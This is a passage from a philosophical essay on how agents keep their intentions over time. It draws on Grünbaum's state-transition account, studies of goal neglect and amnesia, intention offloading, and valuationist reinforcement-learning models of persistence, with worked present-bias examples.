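3. An agent with nothing but the record therefore has to consider what it implies and decide afresh.
4. An agent that keeps deciding afresh reconsiders too much. Its commitments lose the stability that long actions and plans depend on.
5. So an agent with stable commitments must retain the commitment itself, as well as any facts about having made it.

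Leonard Shelby's notes in *Memento* illustrate the third step, since he cannot tell what they require of him. But Shelby has lost nearly all his recent past, and his records are on paper, so either of these might explain his trouble. Grünbaum therefore imagines a second Shelby whose notes are inside his brain. This Shelby can store and recall messages about his past in words, pictures or any other format, and lacks only a memory for commitments. When "stop by bookstore" comes into his head, he still has to consider what to do about it, like someone who has received a message, because having the record in his brain doesn't make it a commitment.

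Grünbaum calls his alternative the *state-transition account*. A woman knows her own address even when she is asleep. If somebody asks for it, this knowledge becomes active, and she doesn't first have to find evidence that she used to believe it. The commuter's commitment likewise has a standing form, which doesn't affect her work, and at half past five it becomes active in *working memory*, the small store of information a person is using at the moment. She has no message to interpret. She can also call the commitment up earlier, so if a colleague suggests a drink at half past five, she can plan around the bookshop without asking herself whether she still wants the novel.

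I find the fourth step the least secure. A commuter who reads a note at half past five and decides again has reconsidered once, for a few seconds, which is hardly constant deliberation. Reconsidering would do real damage if she did it at every street corner, or when her feet hurt and she was likely to decide differently. Her record could also contain more than Shelby's does. If it shows that she thought the matter through this morning, and she knows that nothing has changed, she can accept the earlier decision without going over the reasons. Grünbaum could answer that accepting it is still a decision. It is, but a much smaller one, and he needs to show that even this would make plans unstable.

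### Failure of access or failure of commitment

Goal neglect may be weaker support for Grünbaum than it looks. The participants knew the rule and didn't act on it, but they may have been fully committed to obeying the sign and failed to bring the rule to mind in the fraction of a second when they needed it. Neglect would then be an ordinary failure to recall something they knew, and memory for commitments would not be special.

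Much of the evidence fits this reply. In a second report under the same title, Baddeley, Duncan and Emslie (1992) say that a single correct response is enough to end the neglect. One success could easily make a rule more accessible, but it would be odd if it created a missing commitment. Elisa, Balaguer-Ballester and Parris (2016), in *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample*, found that people who reported more problems with attention were more prone to neglect. Arabacı, Cakir and Parris (2024), in *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities*, applied magnetic pulses to part of the left prefrontal cortex that helps to hold information in mind. Once the analysis allowed for age and reasoning ability, their 26 volunteers neglected the sign less than after a sham treatment. They also did better on a test of working memory.

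Competition from another goal may also be part of the explanation. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* (Roca, García and colleagues, 2018) describes a man with dementia who had to list words beginning with "p" and then list animals. He named four animals correctly, the first of which began with "p". After naming another animal that began with "p", he went back to the first task and listed words beginning with "p" that were not animals. In the letter task, the instruction to watch one side may similarly continue to control what people do when the sign appears.

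"Access" needs some care, though, because the participants could access the rule to answer a question about it but not to read the letters. Grünbaum can describe this as a standing commitment that failed to become active. A critic can describe it as one stored rule with two routes to it, one of them blocked. Both descriptions predict that a prompt will help, so the recoveries in the letter task do not favour either.

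A person who had the rule in mind at the moment for acting, and still didn't act, would be better evidence for a separate failure of commitment. Luria's patient, who said that he must raise his hand when the light was on, comes close, as does the man with the string. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* notes that such dissociations between knowing and doing do not seem to come from an inability to move or a failure to understand. Although these are isolated observations of people with serious brain damage, and nobody has reproduced them on demand as the Cambridge group did with goal neglect, a lapse of access does not explain them.

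### A habit of obeying notes

Reading a record need not raise the question of what to do, though Grünbaum's third step assumes that it does. Suppose a woman has no memory for commitments but has a firm habit of doing whatever her notebook says, just as she stops at a red light. At half past five she reads "bookshop" and turns left. She doesn't deliberate, so her plans are as stable as anyone's. Although the habit contains nothing about a novel and the notebook contains no commitment, together they keep her to her plan, which is the role Grünbaum wanted a special memory to fill. A language-model agent whose training disposes it to follow the text in its context may work in roughly this way.

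The model of Gilbert and colleagues also suggests how little is needed for an intention to produce an action. It connects a cue to a response, and when the connection is strong enough, the cue produces the action. The model has no record that anyone decided anything, and no component that evaluates whether to follow the instruction. This fits Grünbaum's claim that an intention can lead to action without passing through a fact about oneself. But a connection this simple is very little to call a commitment.

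He can accept much of this. He claims that calendars and electronic reminders are not enough for an agent with *no* internal long-term memory of the relevant kind, and a habit of obeying notes is itself a lasting internal state. But he would have to give up the idea that each commitment needs to be in the agent's own memory as a commitment, because a general disposition to act on certain records could be enough for all of them, wherever the records are.

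But the habit must include more than following the notes. The woman must look at her notebook at the right time, which people with poor prospective memory fail to do. Even a note in plain view may not help. The fifteen adults ignored the sign with PLUS and MINUS on the table beside them. She must also cross off what she has done, or she will buy the novel again tomorrow. And she must tell her own current instructions from old ones and from other people's.

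*Memento* illustrates this last problem. Near the end of the story, Shelby leaves himself a false clue about who killed his wife, knowing that he will forget doing so and act on it. The habit works, and he hunts down the man he has chosen. His behaviour is stable and directed at a goal, but he is wrong about what the goal is.

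## Must the agent itself remember its goal?

Leonard Shelby can hunt a killer only because his notes partly substitute for memory. How fully notes could replace memory depends on what memory contributes to persistence, and there is more than one kind of memory. *Episodic memory* is memory of events a person has lived through, such as last night's dinner. *Semantic memory* is knowledge of facts, such as one's date of birth. Episodic memory might seem the more important kind for keeping a purpose, because it lets a person remember making her plan. Researchers can test part of this idea because brain damage sometimes destroys episodic memory but spares much factual knowledge.

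### Caring about a future one cannot imagine

K.C. lost his episodic memory in a motorcycle accident in 1981. He could not recall any experience from his life or imagine a future one. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. didn't know, and described his state of mind as "Blank, I guess". He still knew many facts about his earlier life, including that he had graduated from high school and had once visited New Orleans.

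Writers have often described people with amnesia as trapped in the present. *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) tested this with choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later. If K.C., who had amnesia, lived only in the present, he should value the later sum much less than other people do. If time meant nothing to him, he should ignore the delay and always take the larger sum.

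K.C. might, for example, have to choose between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year. The immediate sum rose or fell depending on his answer, and six such choices were enough to estimate what immediate sum he valued as much as $2,000 in a year. The delays ranged from a week to ten years. Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which psychologists call *delay discounting*. K.C. discounted later rewards too, at about the same rate as healthy people his age.

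*Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time* (Kwan, 2015) reports results for six men with amnesia, including K.C., and 20 healthy adults. All six men were within one standard deviation of the healthy average. When Kwan asked K.C. how he would spend the money, he couldn't imagine doing anything with it and supposed he would put it in the bank.

K.C. could also explain what regret is, though he could not think of anything he or anyone he knew might regret. He still showed the Allais effect, a tendency to give extra weight to a guaranteed reward, as strongly as other people do. One explanation of the effect is that people expect to regret gambling and losing. Craver and colleagues conclude that he could take the future into account without being able to picture it. He may have relied on what he had long known about money.

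A sample of six patients is too small to rule out a modest loss, because healthy people also differ a great deal in how willing they are to wait, as *The Role of Memory in Temporal Discounting* (2026) points out. There is also some evidence on the other side. According to *Subjective Time in Dementia*, people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease discount the future more steeply if their episodic memory is worse. But these conditions can affect more than episodic memory. *Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting* notes that discounting is particularly steep in patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Concern for later rewards may depend more on that area than on the hippocampus.

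Imagination may still have some influence. Healthy people tend to become more patient if they first imagine an event in their own lives at the time the reward is due. Kwan expected this not to work for people with amnesia, but it worked about as well for most of her patients as for the healthy adults. K.C.'s result was the weakest, with a borderline score. Kwan also describes a study by Palombo and colleagues in which patients imagined spending a particular sum, and this did not make them more patient.

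### Choosing to wait and carrying out a plan

Someone who chooses $2,000 in a year has nothing to remember, because both options are on the screen and the task ends when he answers. The money in these experiments was hypothetical, so the patients did not have to come back and collect it. Carrying out a plan would have been much harder for K.C., who also had trouble learning new facts. His concern for the future doesn't show that he could keep an intention until the time came to act on it.

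The choices also did not require anyone to learn what was worth having. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* describes a gambling game in which players have to discover which decks of cards pay best. Patients with hippocampal damage never developed the usual preference for the good decks. They might fail at a long project in unfamiliar surroundings for the same reason, however much they cared about its outcome.

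But a patient like K.C. might stay on course without remembering a plan. Kwan notes that repeated testing did not systematically change patients' rates of discounting. Someone who forgot a decision but had stable preferences would therefore tend to make the same decision again, which is how the proximal conception explains persistence in general. But a patient like K.C. would persist in this way only if something presented him with the choice at the right moment, as the experimenters did.

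### Leaving the intention somewhere else

People often set up cues outside their heads to trigger an intention later, such as a phone alert or a parcel by the front door. This is called *intention offloading*. *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* (Gilbert, 2014) introduced a simple computer task for studying it. Ten numbered circles appear in a box, and the participant drags them in numerical order to the bottom edge, where they disappear. At the start she also gets a special instruction, such as to drag circle 3 to the top instead. She can try to remember this, or immediately move circle 3 close to the top so that its position will remind her when its turn comes.

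Gilbert interrupted some participants with an arithmetic question. These participants forgot more of their special instructions than the others did when they couldn't set reminders, but when they could, they set more reminders than the others and performed just as well.

*Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) discusses a harder version of the task, in which people can earn more points for each instruction if they do without reminders. People typically carry out about 50 to 60 per cent of the instructions from memory, and 90 to 100 per cent with reminders. Suppose someone remembers 55 per cent unaided, earning 10 points for each success, and gets everything right with reminders. She averages 5.5 points per instruction unaided, so she should use reminders only if they earn her more than that. People consistently use reminders more often than they should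 by this calculation. Their choice depends partly on how good they think their memory is, which can be quite different from how good it is.

These delays last only seconds, but the commuter's intention has to last all day. So Gilbert also offered participants small bonuses for visiting a web page two, five and seven days later. Those who did well in the circle task collected slightly more of the bonuses.

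### What happens when people trust a reminder

A reminder could either back up an intention that someone still has in mind or replace it. Dupre and Ball (*Let it go*, 2026) investigated this with 320 students and a task like the one in the sleep experiment, in which people press the space bar when they spot a word and then type its partner. During the wait beforehand, the students occasionally answered on-screen questions about what they were thinking.

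One group had no reminders. The others did a first session in which the word pairs appeared on the screen when they needed them, as the experimenters had promised. Before the second session, the experimenters told some of these students that the reminders were certain to appear again, and told the rest that the chance was 50 per cent. During the wait, students who were certain of a reminder thought about the intention about 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 31 per cent for those with even odds and 40 per cent for those without reminders. The students who were certain thought more about the task in front of them. The groups had not clearly differed in the first session, so people seem to need some experience of a reminder before they think less about the intention.

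The experimenters then withheld the reminders from about half the students. Students who had been certain they would get reminders carried out only 15 per cent of their intentions, while those who had never expected any carried out 29 per cent. This suggests that the reminder had partly replaced the intention in their minds, although the statistical evidence for the difference is weak. They may also have learned the words less carefully, or the missing reminder may have confused them. Dupre and Ball speculate that people who trust a reminder still keep a different goal in mind, which includes knowing that the information exists and where to find it.

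### Can a notebook hold an intention?

If a reminder can replace an intention in someone's thoughts, perhaps the intention is partly in the reminder. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the general argument in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who finds his way to a museum by looking up its address in a notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up.

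One can extend this argument to intentions. If the commuter has a firm habit of following the notes in her notebook, the entry "novel, bookshop" settles what she will do, just as an intention in her head would.

One objection is that writing does nothing by itself. Otto's notebook gives him only a fact, and his wish to see the museum is still in his head. The commuter's note works only because she is already disposed to act on it. Perhaps this disposition is her real intention, and the note just supplies the details.

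An experiment with learning programs shows how much the surroundings can contribute. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that the agent observed some other particular thing earlier. If a reader marks her place by folding the corner of a page, the fold guarantees that she saw the page unfolded before. They prove that an agent can shorten any history containing an artifact by at least one observation without losing information about what it will observe next:

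$$I(O_{t+1};H)=I(O_{t+1};H')$$

Here $H$ is the full history, $H'$ is the shortened one and $O_{t+1}$ is the next observation. $I$ measures how much information one variable gives about another.

Martin and colleagues then trained programs to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid, with a reward for reaching it. Some programs could see the shortest path marked on the grid. One of these, with 16 adjustable numbers for each possible action, earned more reward than a program with 64 that could not see a path. The path reduced the memory a program needed, but the programs learned to follow it only because there was a reward at the end. This supports the objection, since the agent still needed its own tendency to follow the route that its surroundings supplied.

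Patients with prefrontal damage can lose that tendency while their record of what to do remains intact. *Prospective Memory Impairment and Executive Dysfunction in Prefrontal Lobe Damaged Patients* describes one patient, G.P., who started none of the actions due at a set time but carried out 15 correctly after a prompt, about as many as healthy people do. G.P.'s record was not enough to make G.P. act even though it was in the brain, so notebooks are not the only records with this weakness. Defenders of the extended mind can reply that any stored intention depends on something else to turn it into action. If so, the objection shows only that a note is not a *whole* intention, and it could still be part of one, with the reader supplying the rest.

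### What a note and its reader must do together

The note and the reader have to select, correct and stop behaviour between them, and they can divide the work as follows.

| What has to happen | What the note can supply | What the reader has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The goal comes up at the right time | An alarm, or a place where she will see it | A habit of looking, if there is no alarm |
| She acts without deciding again | Wording that shows the matter is settled | A disposition to follow such notes |
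| She finds another way if the usual one fails | The end as well as the means: "get the novel", not just "turn left" | Knowledge of other ways to get it |
| She stops when the goal is met or has become pointless | What counts as finished, and why she wanted it | Noticing this and crossing out the note |
| An old or forged note has no effect | A date and a signature | Checking them |

Better tools can reduce how much a person has to remember. *Using an interactive digital calendar with mobile phone reminders by senior people* points out that people have to remember to look at a diary or notebook, whereas a phone can prompt them. *Metamemory* describes a small trial by El Haj and colleagues in which people with Alzheimer's disease missed fewer planned events with a smartphone calendar than with a paper one.

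When the tool can't do this, the person using it has to learn to. *Memory rehabilitation* describes a 19-year-old with severe memory deficits who learned to use a memory notebook in stages. The patient learned what the sections were for, then how to write in them, and finally how to use the notebook in everyday life. The training was intensive and took six months.

An agent need not remember its goals. It can store them outside itself, as AI agents with intention stores do, as long as something in the agent reliably leads it to act on them. A note cannot supply that disposition. Someone who lacked it could write "always do what the notebook says" on the first page, but she would have no tendency to follow that instruction either.

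### How an intention can change without anyone reconsidering it

A written note has one advantage over memory because its wording stays the same. *Beyond Deliberation* proposes that the brain reworks stored intentions while a person is not thinking about them. The programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology conference (ESPP 2026) lists Frederik Junker as the speaker. His example is a woman whose chosen career gradually stops appealing to her. Suppose she has decided to become a children's nurse at a particular hospital.

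Junker describes three processes. Replay of past disappointments can lower the value her brain attaches to the plan. The plan's emotional tone can also change, so that the thought of the hospital becomes gloomy. This affects both how readily the plan comes to mind and how much she wants to carry it out. Memories also become more abstract as they lose detail, so her intention to work on one ward may become an intention to look after sick children somewhere.

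Abstraction affects her choices differently from a loss of value. Her original intention ruled out jobs at other hospitals before she considered how good they were. Once the intention becomes more general, a similar job in another city no longer conflicts with it, so she may consider that job even if she values it no more than before.

She need not notice any of this. Junker suggests that some process in the mind compares the benefits of deliberating with the drawbacks, and starts deliberation only when there is a strong enough signal, such as a conflict or a marked change of feeling. Many small changes could accumulate before that happens.

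The proposal draws on research into how memories in general change, and it is still a hypothesis that intentions change in the same way. Testing this directly would be hard because an experimenter would have to measure someone's intention repeatedly over several months, and asking her about her plans might well make her reconsider them.

### When it is still the same purpose

Junker distinguishes a change *in* an intention from a change *around* it. A change is in the intention if it alters the stored representations that control what the agent does or that she reasons from when making further plans. If someone forgets why nursing appealed to her but still applies for the job and plans her life around it, the change is only around her intention.

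The distinction is difficult to apply to a loss of motivation, which looks like a change in the intention because motivation helps determine what the agent does. It seems better to say that she has the same purpose and holds it less strongly. Otherwise, a bad night's sleep would be enough to give her a new intention. If the purpose eventually stops influencing her choices altogether, she has only a goal representation left, even if she can still describe the plan perfectly.

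For abstraction, it helps to ask what would now complete the pursuit. At first only a job at that hospital would have completed it, but now a job on any children's ward would. If she chose the hospital because it was a convenient place to nurse children, her purpose is the same and she has become more flexible about how to achieve it. If she chose it because her mother had worked there, her purpose has changed, since a job elsewhere would end her search without giving her what she originally wanted.

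Her present intention could be the same in both cases, and only her original reason would distinguish them. If she has forgotten that reason, she may be unable to tell whether she has kept her purpose. She could find out from an old letter explaining why she wanted the job, but she would still have to decide whether to return to the earlier aim.

An agent can lose its purpose even if each change is small. A children's nurse might gradually move to managing a ward and then to selling hospital equipment, without ever deciding to give up nursing. If a chance to nurse children would no longer affect anything she does, she has lost her original purpose, even though each stage grew out of the one before.

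## How much of persistence can valuation explain?

Junker's nurse can still say what her plan was, but it no longer motivates her. A valuationist would say that the value she attaches to nursing has fallen, and that nothing else was ever keeping her to the plan. If so, people persist in a purpose for as long as they value it enough, and intentions explain very little. Much of the case for this view comes from *reinforcement learning*, a theory of how animals and machines learn from rewards which actions to choose.

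### Reinforcement learning as a model of agency

In each *state*, a reinforcement-learning agent chooses an *action*, which helps determine the next state. It may also receive a *reward*, a number that measures how good the immediate result is. Aronowitz's *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* uses tic-tac-toe as an example. For the player of noughts, the states are the positions on the board and the actions are the free squares. The next state also depends on where the opponent puts her cross. A win earns a point, a defeat loses one, and everything else earns nothing.

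Most moves earn no reward, so the agent can't choose between them by reward alone. It needs to estimate *value*, which is the total reward it can expect from now on. The value of a state depends on the values of the states it can lead to, and the *Bellman equation* expresses this:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\right]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$ if the agent always acts as well as possible. $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that this action leads to state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward for each step the agent must wait for it.

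The agent can learn these values from experience. de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, describes a mouse that hears a sound and then gets some cheese. The mouse corrects its estimate by the difference between what it found and what it expected:

$$\delta=[r+V(s')]-V(s)$$

At first the sound has no value for the mouse, so a reward of 1 produces an error of 1, and the value of the sound rises to 1. The next time, the mouse expects the cheese after the sound, so there is no error. If a light regularly comes before the sound, the light gains value too. Value spreads backwards in this way from a reward to much earlier events, which is how the theory connects what an agent does now with results that may be weeks away.

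An agent that knows how its surroundings work can also plan. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. In experiments with two stages of choice, people's first choices depend on how likely each option is to lead to a good second stage, as expected if they simulate both stages. The paper uses this finding to argue against Bratman, who holds that forming an intention ends deliberation and turns a person's attention from ends to means. An agent that simulates its options compares whole routes along with the outcomes they lead to, so it chooses means and ends together.

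This is a plausible account of how someone makes a plan. It doesn't explain why she would follow Monday's plan on Tuesday, when she could run the simulation again and get a different answer.

### A long project as a chain of present choices

Sripada's *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025) sets out valuationism, which treats a long project as a series of choices about what to do next, held together by stable values.

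An agent that always chooses the option it currently values most can persist more than one might expect. Suppose a finished wardrobe is worth 10 to someone, and the effort of each of its four assembly stages counts as −2. Before she starts, the job is worth 10 − 8 = 2. After two stages, finishing it is worth 10 − 4 = 6, because only half the work remains. If a friend then invites her to a film worth 5 to her, and she can't do both, she will go on with the wardrobe, although the same invitation would have stopped her from starting. She returns to it after lunch for the same reason. She looks committed, but she is only choosing the best option at each point.

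Valuation also explains why she would stop. If the wardrobe turns out to be too big for the room, its value falls, and she has less reason to continue. An agent that consults up-to-date values passes the outcome devaluation test that Adams's overtrained rats failed.

But something has to keep the values stable. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada gives this role to the reward function.

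The reward function specifies what the agent seeks for its own sake. Biology or a designer has to supply it, and learning cannot change it, because learning needs a fixed standard of success. More specific aims can develop from it. Sripada's example is a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. The fan's innate responses to companionship and athletic skill become attached to the team, and its fortunes then become a source of reward in their own right.

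What counts as reward in a person is less clear. De Font-Reaulx considers someone trying to prove the Goldbach conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers. If rewards are innate signals, such as those from food, sex and injury, then she does mathematics only as a means to more of the pleasant ones. If the reward is achieving goals she has acquired, the theory has to explain how she acquired them, and learning a goal already seems to require a target. He proposes that reward signals are evidence about a more basic kind of value, much as signals from the eye are evidence about distance. The mind's target is then always basic value, but its estimates of what has that value can change.

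Some reinforcement learning researchers doubt that reward can capture every purpose. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the idea that all goals amount to maximising a reward signal as one of the field's dogmas.

### The evidence that people choose by value

Sripada draws on several kinds of research. Reinforcement-learning models explain a good deal about attention and working memory as well as the choice of actions. Brain imaging shows that the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex respond more strongly the more a person expects to gain. Both regions respond to food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes, and their activity predicts people's choices among such goods. Other models successfully predict what people choose, and how long they take, when options such as cars differ in cost, safety and style. These models assume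 that people add up advantages of different kinds.

He also argues that it is hard to see how people could manage without a common scale. They would need separate rules for trading money against leisure, leisure against safety, and so on. If a food stopped agreeing with someone, she would have to revise every rule that involved it.

Most of this evidence concerns options that people face at the time. People probably do choose between the film and the wardrobe by value, but the evidence is little help in judging whether value alone can keep someone to a plan for a week.

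Critics object that people often choose by rules of thumb, without working out each option's worth. Some learning algorithms also store only tendencies to act, from which nobody can recover the values of the actions. Sripada replies that value still matters earlier, when the agent learns those tendencies or selects a rule of thumb, though he acknowledges that the evidence remains contested. His reply matters for persistence because a person who sticks to a plan appears to act without comparing values at the time, and his account allows for this.

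### A task that is better done early

Suppose a task has a value of −6 to an agent on the day she does it and 20 the week after. She can do it on any day from Monday to Friday, but each day's delay carries a 10 per cent risk of losing the chance.

If she gives all amounts their full weight, doing the task today is worth 20 − 6 = 14, and leaving it until tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 14 = 12.6. She does it on Monday and needs no intention. The same is true if she is impatient in the ordinary way, discounting every amount by the same proportion for each day she has to wait. Postponing the task then shrinks its total value by that proportion too, so a task worth doing at all is still best done today.

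*Present bias*, by contrast, gives immediate costs and benefits extra weight over all later ones. Suppose she halves everything that comes after today. Doing the task on Monday is then worth −6 + 0.5 × 20 = 4. If she leaves it until Tuesday, she halves the cost too, because it is also in the future, and the task is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 14 = 6.3.

| Day she does the task | Chance that she still can | Value to her on Monday |
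|---|---|---|
| Monday | 100% | 4.00 |
| Tuesday | 90% | 6.30 |
| Wednesday | 81% | 5.67 |
| Thursday | 73% | 5.10 |
| Friday | 66% | 4.59 |

On Monday she would most like to do the task on Tuesday. But on Tuesday the cost is immediate and counts in full, so she again compares 4 for acting now with 6.3 for acting the next day, and waits. She does the same each day until Friday, when she can't postpone the task any longer. Judged on Monday, waiting until Friday is worth 4.59, with a 34 per cent risk that she never does the task. Forming an intention on Monday to act on Tuesday, and keeping it, would have been worth 6.3, with a 10 per cent risk.

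Knowing her own habits would not help her, because even if she foresees on Monday that she will wait until Friday, 4.59 is still better than 4.

### Grünbaum's case against reinforcement learning

*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* discusses a disagreeable task of this kind. Grünbaum considers three ways reinforcement learning might explain how people do it early in the week, and rejects them all.

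The idea that people's actions reveal their true preferences doesn't explain why someone who hates filling in a tax return does it anyway, which is the behaviour that needs explaining. It implies only that she can't have found the task worse than her other options, and the same would follow for someone who enjoys it.

She might instead work out how the risk grows and adopt a policy of acting early, but the agent in the example has already taken the risk into account. She would prefer acting at once to acting tomorrow only if a day's delay carried a risk of more than about 43 per cent. On Monday she may well adopt a policy of doing the task on Tuesday, but if she reevaluates it on Tuesday, she will drop it.

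The remaining explanation relies on rehearsal. By simulating the early action, she could build a *successor representation*, a stored prediction of which states tend to follow from the current one. This might let her join several steps, such as clearing her desk and opening the file, into a single unit, which would help her carry on once she had begun. But she would still have to begin on Tuesday, even though beginning on Wednesday looks better.

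Grünbaum blames all three failures on the proximal conception, in which memory only supplies information. The example partly supports him, because the agent has information about the cost, the payment and the odds, and still postpones the task.

### How a valuationist could answer

The simplest answer is that many people are less biased than this. Anyone who gives later amounts more than about 81 per cent of their full weight will do the task on Monday without needing an intention.

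Foresight can also serve some of the functions of an intention. Suppose she gives later amounts 65 per cent of their weight and can predict her own behaviour. Doing the task at once is now worth −6 + 0.65 × 20 = 7 on any day. On Thursday she would wait for Friday. She would also wait on Wednesday, because doing the task on Friday would then be worth 7.37 to her. On Tuesday she acts, because she predicts that she would otherwise put the task off until Friday, which is worth only 6.63 from Tuesday. On Monday she foresees that she will act on Tuesday, so she waits, because doing the task then is worth 8.19.

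This agent puts the task off and then does it on Tuesday, when she could easily postpone it again. Valuation and foresight are enough to explain this, so Grünbaum's conclusion is too strong if it covers every model that works by present choices. But she acts on Tuesday because she doesn't trust herself to do it later. If a friend guaranteed that she would do the task on Wednesday, she would take the extra day. Someone who had settled on Tuesday might well do the task that day anyway, so an experimenter could offer people such a guarantee and see who accepts.

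More biased agents need something else, and Sripada's point about learning suggests a possibility. Over many such tasks, an agent who always waited until Friday would average about 9.2 per task, while one who always acted on Monday would average 14. A learning process that reinforces whatever brings the most total reward will therefore favour acting early, and the agent can follow the learned tendency without comparing today with tomorrow. This could explain why some people always do unpleasant jobs first. It is less helpful in explaining how someone sticks to a decision to do an unfamiliar task on Tuesday when they chose that day for no special reason.

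She would have to rely on her plans in general to do that. Sripada argues that people assign value to the different brain systems that recommend actions, depending on how accurate, quick and effortful each has been. He cites experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman in which people relied more on planning when accuracy was better rewarded, but only if planning made them more accurate. Similarly, she could learn that following a plan she made earlier usually turns out better than following her mood at the time. Her values would lead her to rely on the plan, and the plan would determine what she does.

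This is probably the valuationist's best answer, but it works only if the plan stays in memory and settles what she does without her comparing the options again. That makes the plan very similar to an intention. Valuation would explain why people rely on such states, but it would not replace them.

Perhaps adopting a plan changes the values themselves. If breaking the plan would make her feel bad enough (just over 2.3 on the example's scale), she will act on Tuesday. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes a broader change of this kind, in which people have different effective value functions when choosing a goal and when pursuing one.

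A penalty of this sort can only outweigh the attraction of waiting, whereas the screening that *Beyond Deliberation* describes would stop her from considering it. With a penalty of 2.4, a slightly better reason to wait would be enough to change her mind, but it would have no effect if she never considered waiting.

Aronowitz suggests that a theory of value might accommodate this, because an agent has to divide up its possibilities before it can value them. She imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist, but still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy for lunch. Masha's old values survive in the way she divides her options. Similarly, someone who decides on Monday to do a task the next day may wake up wondering whether to do it before or after lunch. Waiting until Wednesday doesn't occur to her, so she never weighs it against acting on Tuesday. A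 valuationist could accept this, but would then have to explain how Monday's decision changed the options that came to mind on Tuesday.

### When rewards lose their pull

If people persist because of what they value, damage to their ability to value things should make them abandon their projects, even if they still remember them. *Apathy* is a lack of interest, concern or enthusiasm. Patients with *abulia* initiate little, take no interest in their surroundings and stop expressing emotion spontaneously. Abulia can follow damage to the inner surfaces of the frontal lobes or to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

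*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff et al., 2013) describes a 41-year-old man, KD, who had strokes on both sides of his basal ganglia. He recovered physically within days, but he changed from outgoing to withdrawn. He lost his job and then lacked the impetus to claim unemployment benefit. Although he had been a keen music lover, he didn't set up his music system after moving flat because he "couldn't be bothered". His intelligence was normal and he was not depressed. He knew he had changed but showed little concern.

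Adam and colleagues tested KD's response to rewards by tracking his eyes. In one task, he had to look at a target when a light turned from red to amber to green. He earned more the sooner he looked after the light turned green, but paid a 10p fine if he looked before then. The amber light lasted for an unpredictable time, so to win a large reward he had to risk preparing the movement early. Healthy volunteers made early movements on 42 per cent of trials, and KD on 8 per cent. In another task, only targets on one side earned money. The volunteers looked at that side about 13 milliseconds faster than at the other, but KD was equally fast on both.

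An hour after a single dose of levodopa, a drug that the brain turns into dopamine, KD was 27 milliseconds faster towards the rewarded side. This preference faded during four weeks off the drug and returned when he took ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors. While taking ropinirole, he also became more talkative and interested in events, and he found a job.

KD's case shows that intelligence and awareness of one's situation are not enough to keep a person's projects going. It also links his loss of drive to a weaker response to reward, since his drive and his response to reward improved together. But Adam and colleagues point out that dopamine may have helped him overcome the effort of acting, rather than making rewards matter more.

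The case does not separate valuation from intention. KD may have intended to set up his music system and failed to keep the intention, or he may never have decided to do it. He could evidently keep to a task when other people organised it, because he completed 500 trials of the traffic-light task in a session. His difficulty seems to have been greatest when he had to start things himself.

*Reward sensitivity and action in Parkinson's disease patients with and without apathy* gives estimates that apathy affects up to 70 per cent of patients with the disease. In *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease*, apathetic patients were less willing than other patients to make an effort mainly when the reward was small. The effort itself did not put them off any more than it did the others. A shortage of dopamine instead made patients less willing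 to work hard for large rewards. KD's recovery on dopamine drugs therefore doesn't mean that apathy is simply a lack of dopamine.

These patients have a weakened response to reward, but a large enough reward can still get them to act, so they can't show whether a purpose would survive if valuation disappeared altogether. Patients with the most severe abulia may not show this either, because when someone initiates almost nothing, an observer can hardly tell whether they have lost the purpose or are unable to begin.

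### EVR's trouble with deciding

EVR, the accountant who kept a very high IQ but took hours over everyday tasks, was a different kind of patient. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe him as prudent and responsible until he was 35, when surgery for a brain tumour damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This is one of the regions whose activity rises with the value of what a person expects to gain.

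Eslinger and Damasio, who reported the case in 1985, found that he could no longer meet his responsibilities at home or at work. He did so well on tests that people had thought he was malingering. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours. He would compare the menus and seating plans, drive to each place to see how busy it was, and still be unable to decide.

EVR knew a great deal about the restaurants and wanted to eat out. If damaged valuation prevented him from choosing one, people need valuation to form intentions as well as to carry them out. His memory and intelligence could not make up for the loss of valuation, which would help explain why he could no longer manage his working life.

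The example of the two equally good bookshops suggests another explanation. A healthy commuter who can't rank the shops just picks one. EVR may have valued the restaurants normally but lost the ability to pick when the comparison gave no clear winner. He would then have had trouble settling on an option, which is the role planning theory gives to intention. Both explanations predict that he would keep driving from one restaurant to the next, so this behaviour doesn't show which is right. It is also little evidence of whether he could have kept to a decision.

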